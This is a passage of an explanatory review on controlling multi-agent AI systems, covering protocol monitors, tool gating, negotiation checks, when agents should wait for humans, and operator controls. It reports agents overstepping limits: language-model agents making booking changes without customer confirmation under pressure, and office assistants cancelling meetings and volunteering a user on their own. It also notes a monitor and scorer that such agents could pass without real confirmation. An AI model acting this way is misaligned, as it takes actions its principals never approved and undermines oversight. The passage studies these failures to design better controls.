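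In one common fault, similar to the late acceptance in the small example, a coordinator stopped after receiving the expected number of messages, even though another agent might still need to resend a message after a failed step.

The checks covered only safety properties, such as the absence of deadlocks, in which every agent waits for another. Xia and colleagues left out liveness because some tasks allow endless loops, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft. On the hardest tasks, the checker sometimes ran out of time. The model then simplified the protocol, which occasionally removed behaviour the task needed.

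Agents based on GPT-5-mini then carried out the tasks, with 432 runs for each of four arrangements. In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs with a deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the instructions, and a monitor that blocks undeclared messages and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the instructions only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
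| A mediator that handles all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitor didn't check the order of steps, and the deadlocks that remained under it came from agents taking permitted steps in the wrong order. The mediator prevented more deadlocks, but agents under it could not adapt when a tool failed.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces the order of steps by offering the model only the tools it may use at that point. In a test on airline customer service, agents had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, and simulated customers pressed them to skip this step. Ordinary agents made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while Concordat agents made none. Concordat also limits spending. An agent that hands work to another gives up part of its budget, so the two can't spend the same allowance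 twice.

Checking only the final booking would have missed most of these violations. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the booking ended up as expected. Concordat's perfect score should also be read with caution, because the same keyword test unlocks the tools and scores the run, and it would accept "yes, but not that one" as confirmation.

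### What a message check can't reveal

In a negotiation, a program can settle some questions but not others:

| Question | Can a program settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is this message a valid offer, acceptance or refusal? | Yes, if the agents use a fixed format |
| Did the steps come in the right order? | Yes, from the message record |
| Is the price within the agent's limit? | Yes, if the program knows the limit |
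| Does every task have exactly one holder? | Yes, if it can see every agent's record |
| Does the bid match the agent's true cost? | Not if only the bidder knows the cost |
| Could the agent have got better terms? | Not without knowing what the other side would have accepted |

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) proposes checks of the first two kinds for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents delegate work and negotiate. A2A specifies how messages travel but not what counts as a sound negotiation. Under the proposal, each offer would have a fixed format, and a program between the agents would return any offer that has the wrong turn number or allocates more than is available. In auctions, bidders would first send a code calculated from their bid and reveal the bid later, so they couldn't change it in between. If an agent made an offer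 that was worse for itself than its last one, the program would flag the offer but still deliver it.

Fixed formats also make agreements easier to recognise. When agents bargained in free text, a program that looked for acceptances first reported success in 70% of trials. A corrected version reported 90% in 30 new trials. The researchers read the three trials it had marked as failures and found that two were agreements the program had missed.

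Albayaydh and Zhao ran only part of their planned experiments, using two small Llama models. In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of the good it preferred would produce a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly would produce 300, or 75% of the maximum.

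With a fixed format, every trial ended in agreement. Adding the message checks changed the average value only slightly, from 75.8% to 78.2% of the best possible for one model and from 83.5% to 82.8% for the other. Results also varied less from trial to trial. The checks kept the deals valid, but many were still well short of the best possible.

An auction test showed why honesty is harder to check. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and, in the study's example, 65 and 40 to the others. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so the bidder who valued the item at 90 couldn't gain by bidding any other amount. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Both models always won, and any bid above 65 would have led to the same price. But if a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item at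 a loss of 5. The checking program could confirm that the winner paid the right price, but not that the bid was honest, because the true value appeared only in the bidder's private instructions. The bidder's own operator could check this before the bid goes out.

The third test was the closest to the work of a robot team. Three agents, each knowing only its own costs, had to divide five tasks. They succeeded in one of 24 trials. The researchers reached their usage limit before they could run the planned versions with a fixed format and message checks, so it is still unknown whether such checks would help agents divide tasks.

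## Limits and fallbacks set before contact is lost

Before contact is lost, operators can decide which tasks agents may trade, how much fuel or money they may spend, which decisions only people may make, who does what if negotiation fails, and which commitments the agents may undo. A program can check a price against an agent's spending limit only if the operator has set that limit. A setting that looks sensible by itself can still cause problems when combined with the way the agents divide tasks.

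### What operators can fix in advance

Assigning one task in advance can shorten or lengthen the total distance the robots travel. In the example of the two robots on a line, robot 1 is at 0, robot 2 is at 9, task x is at 4 and task y is at −5. If the robots auction both tasks, they travel a total of 13. If the operator assigns y to robot 1 and the robots auction only x, robot 2 wins x by bidding 5 against robot 1's 8, and the total falls to 10, the lowest possible. If the operator assigns y to robot 2 instead, that robot passes x on the way, so it wins x with a bid of 0 and travels 14 to do both tasks.

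A fuel cap can leave a task undone. If each robot may travel at most 12 units, the best split is well within the cap because each robot travels only 5. But a sequential auction first awards x to robot 1. Robot 1 would then have to travel 13 units to do both tasks, and robot 2 would have to travel 14 to do y alone, so neither can bid on y. One remedy is to let a robot hand back a task it has won when another task gets no bids. Robot 2 then takes x and robot 1 takes y.

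The default assignment, which applies if talks fail, also needs care, because a lost message can leave one robot following the default and the other following a new agreement. Suppose the default sends robot 1 to x and robot 2 to y, and the robots agree to swap. If only one of them learns that the swap is final, both go to the same task and nobody does the other. A default that gives robot 1 both tasks is safer. An agreement then only has to move x to robot 2, and if robot 1 keeps x until it receives confirmation, the worst result is that both robots visit x.

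If different firms own the robots, the default also determines who pays. If robot 1 must do both tasks unless the firms agree otherwise, its firm will pay up to 8 to get rid of x. If robot 2 must do both, robot 2's firm will pay up to 9 to get rid of y.

If an action needs a person's approval, the agent is barred from taking it while contact is lost. This suits actions that can safely wait, such as entering a fragile site, but not choices the agent must make within minutes to avoid a collision.

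Operators may be willing to give agents more freedom over reversible commitments. A robot can return a task before it sets off, but it can't recover fuel it has burned or a dose of medicine it has delivered. A right to cancel also has to last beyond the next contact with the operator. If that contact comes 30 hours after the agents make a deal, a 24-hour cancellation period expires before the operator learns of it.

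### How long to wait for a person

Often an agent may decide for itself, but a person would probably decide better. Suppose a person's decision is worth H, the agent's own decision is worth A, and each hour of delay costs c. Replies arrive at random at a rate of r per hour, so the average wait is 1/r hours. During a very short time dt, waiting costs c × dt. It brings a reply with probability r × dt, and the reply is worth an extra H − A. Waiting therefore pays while

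r × (H − A) > c.

With H = 10, A = 7 and c = 1, waiting for the person is better than acting at once only if r is greater than 1/3, so the average wait must be under three hours. If the average wait is two hours, waiting is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average, compared with 7 for acting at once. If it is four hours, waiting is worth 6.

The time an agent has already waited doesn't appear in this rule. If a reply is equally likely in every hour, an agent that was right to start waiting should continue, however long the silence lasts. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, reach the same conclusion from a more general model. A time limit makes sense only if conditions change, which can happen in two ways:

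- **Delay becomes more expensive.** Suppose replies take two hours on average and the cost of delay starts at 0.5 per hour and rises by 0.5 every hour. The agent should wait two hours, until the cost reaches 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 per hour, and then act.
- **Silence suggests that the link is down.** Suppose there is an even chance that the link is dead, and replies take an hour on average if it works. With a delay cost of 1 per hour, the agent should stop waiting once the chance of a working link falls below a third. This happens after about 42 minutes.

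If the agent knows that an answer will arrive in T hours, it should wait when c × T is less than H − A, which in this example again means when T is less than three hours. Here, the case for waiting gets stronger as the contact time approaches. An agent that expects an answer in four hours should act at once, but if something prevents it from acting for the first two, it should wait for the remaining two. It should never wait for part of the time and then give up, unless c, H, A or the expected contact time changes.

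T must be the time until the operators' answer arrives, which may be after the next contact. A satellite might pass over its ground station in two hours, but if its operators can't decide during that pass, their answer may have to wait for the next one, an hour and a half later. The total of 3.5 hours is too long to wait. The contact may also fail. If it succeeds with probability q, and the agent will act alone if it fails, waiting is better than acting immediately when q × (H − A) > c × T. For an answer expected in two hours, q must be above two thirds.

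An agent can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting. Suppose replies take four hours on average, and the agent can rearrange its teammates' work so that each hour of delay subtracts only 0.25 from the value of the outcome. If rearranging the work subtracts 1, waiting is worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so the agent does better to rearrange the work and wait than to act at once.

### The office assistants that cancelled meetings

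Scerri and colleagues developed their model after software assistants made embarrassing mistakes in their own office. The Electric Elves project, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each member of a research group an assistant called Friday. The assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, and bid on their users' behalf in auctions that chose speakers for the group's meetings. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues recall in *Electric Elves* (2008) that they set out to study coordination between agents and hadn't expected that deciding how much the agents should do on their own would become a research problem too.

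An early version learned from each user's choices when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The team then gave users five minutes to reply before Friday acted alone. This improved matters at first, but in round-the-clock use the assistants made serious errors:

- One cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
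- Another cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth error was to volunteer a user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The five-minute limit did not account for how much harm a wrong decision would do. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, plans for who may decide, for how long, and what to do if no answer comes. A Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if it heard nothing, ask again, and finally decide for itself. It chose its plan with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. The calculation included the user's location, because users took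 about five minutes on average to reply at their desks but about an hour on a handheld device. It also ruled out postponing the same meeting a fourth time.

These are the model's expected values for four plans. The user plays an active part in the small meetings and mostly listens in the large ones.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
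|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the penalty for keeping people waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so the exact figures mean little. The other columns are more informative. Asking first nearly triples the value of a decision about a small meeting when the user is at a desk, but adds nothing for a large meeting when the user is away.

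The new assistants ran from June to December 2000 for about ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the postponements without help. They also chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person chose in the other two. None of the serious errors happened again, though an assistant sometimes asked its user a few minutes earlier than necessary. The evidence is a before-and-after account with no comparison group, written by researchers who were among the users. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

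Users could also set firm limits. Some banned their assistant from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others insisted on deciding for themselves in certain situations. The planner avoided any step that might lead to a situation where the limits left an assistant with no permitted action. This matters for agents that will lose contact, because separate bans can otherwise combine to leave an agent stuck. Ten limits collected from the users excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the planner and made planning 28% faster.

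The penalty for waiting hardly varied between the speaker auctions, so three lines of code that asked the team leader and later acted alone could replace the elaborate planner. When tested on the records of three past auctions, this simple rule closed them within hours of when the full planner had. But the rule hands over control only once, and in simulations with random penalties and between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

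### An agreement that never reached the navigation system

Agents may also need a fallback after they have reached agreement. In December 2020, the US Air Force tested two bombs that could communicate with each other, under a programme called Golden Horde. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the bombs detected a GPS jammer after release from an F-16. Using priorities that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, they determined that the jammer was not the most important target and agreed on the two targets that ranked highest. But the weapons' software had been loaded incorrectly, so the resulting commands never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

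Anyone checking the bombs' messages would have found a valid agreement, so the test shows that agreement and execution can fail separately. A fallback protects against this kind of fault only if it doesn't depend on the failed connection.

### Controls for one owner and for several

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is the Australian government's report on agents based on language models. It describes a range of controls and leaves each organisation to choose among them according to the possible harm and the cost. An organisation that owns all the agents can apply controls by itself, but agents with different owners also need shared rules and shared technical systems.

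| Aim | One owner | Several owners |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misunderstandings | Messages with a fixed format and required fields | Agreed meanings for important terms |
| Limit authority | Check permission before each sensitive action, and pass on less authority at each handover | Human approval for large or irreversible deals, and confirmation of the terms by both agents |
| Limit resource use | Caps on computing, requests and the number of helper agents | Quotas or prices for shared resources, and automatic pauses |
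| Stop or undo actions | Stop an agent's helpers when it stops, and save earlier states to return to | Cancellation periods and a procedure for disputes |
| Find out who was responsible | Logs that link each agent to an accountable person | Signed records that the owners can combine |

A fixed format is not enough when agents belong to different owners. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July.

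In another example, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Reid and colleagues propose having the agent seek confirmation before committing, and allowing a cooling-off period. An agent that has lost contact can't ask for confirmation or learn that the limit has changed. Its operator could instead give it authority that expires at a set time, for example $20,000 until Friday noon and $5,000 after that.

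Human approval can also become a bottleneck. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests stop checking them properly, and suggest a maximum workload for each reviewer. That limit is harder to keep after a loss of contact, because requests pile up. If 30 agents each save four decisions for a person, 120 requests will be waiting when contact returns. At three minutes each, one reviewer would need six hours to answer them, which would delay the agents further.

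Most of the figures Reid and colleagues cite measure how often failures happen, and are weaker evidence of how well the controls work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues traced about a third of the failures they studied to poor coordination between agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested over 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is a good reason to have different models check each other, but it doesn't show how many failures that would prevent. In a public experiment called AI Village, agents from several companies spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist.

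The evidence for agents with several owners is even less direct. Reid and colleagues rely mainly on simulations and on older kinds of automation, such as the pricing software that raised margins by about 36% at German petrol stations with one or two close competitors. The companies they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, and organisations seldom publish failures they catch internally. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge a wide gap between simplified tests and real use. Other experiments support some controls, such as the safety lead that Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

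An operator can collect more relevant evidence by testing its own system. Reid and colleagues suggest introducing faults, such as delayed replies, contradictory results and missing agents, and checking whether the system keeps their effects from spreading. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests that people review, to see how many the reviewers catch. Before a planned contact gap, an operator could cut the link in the middle of a negotiation and check whether every task still has an agent to do it.
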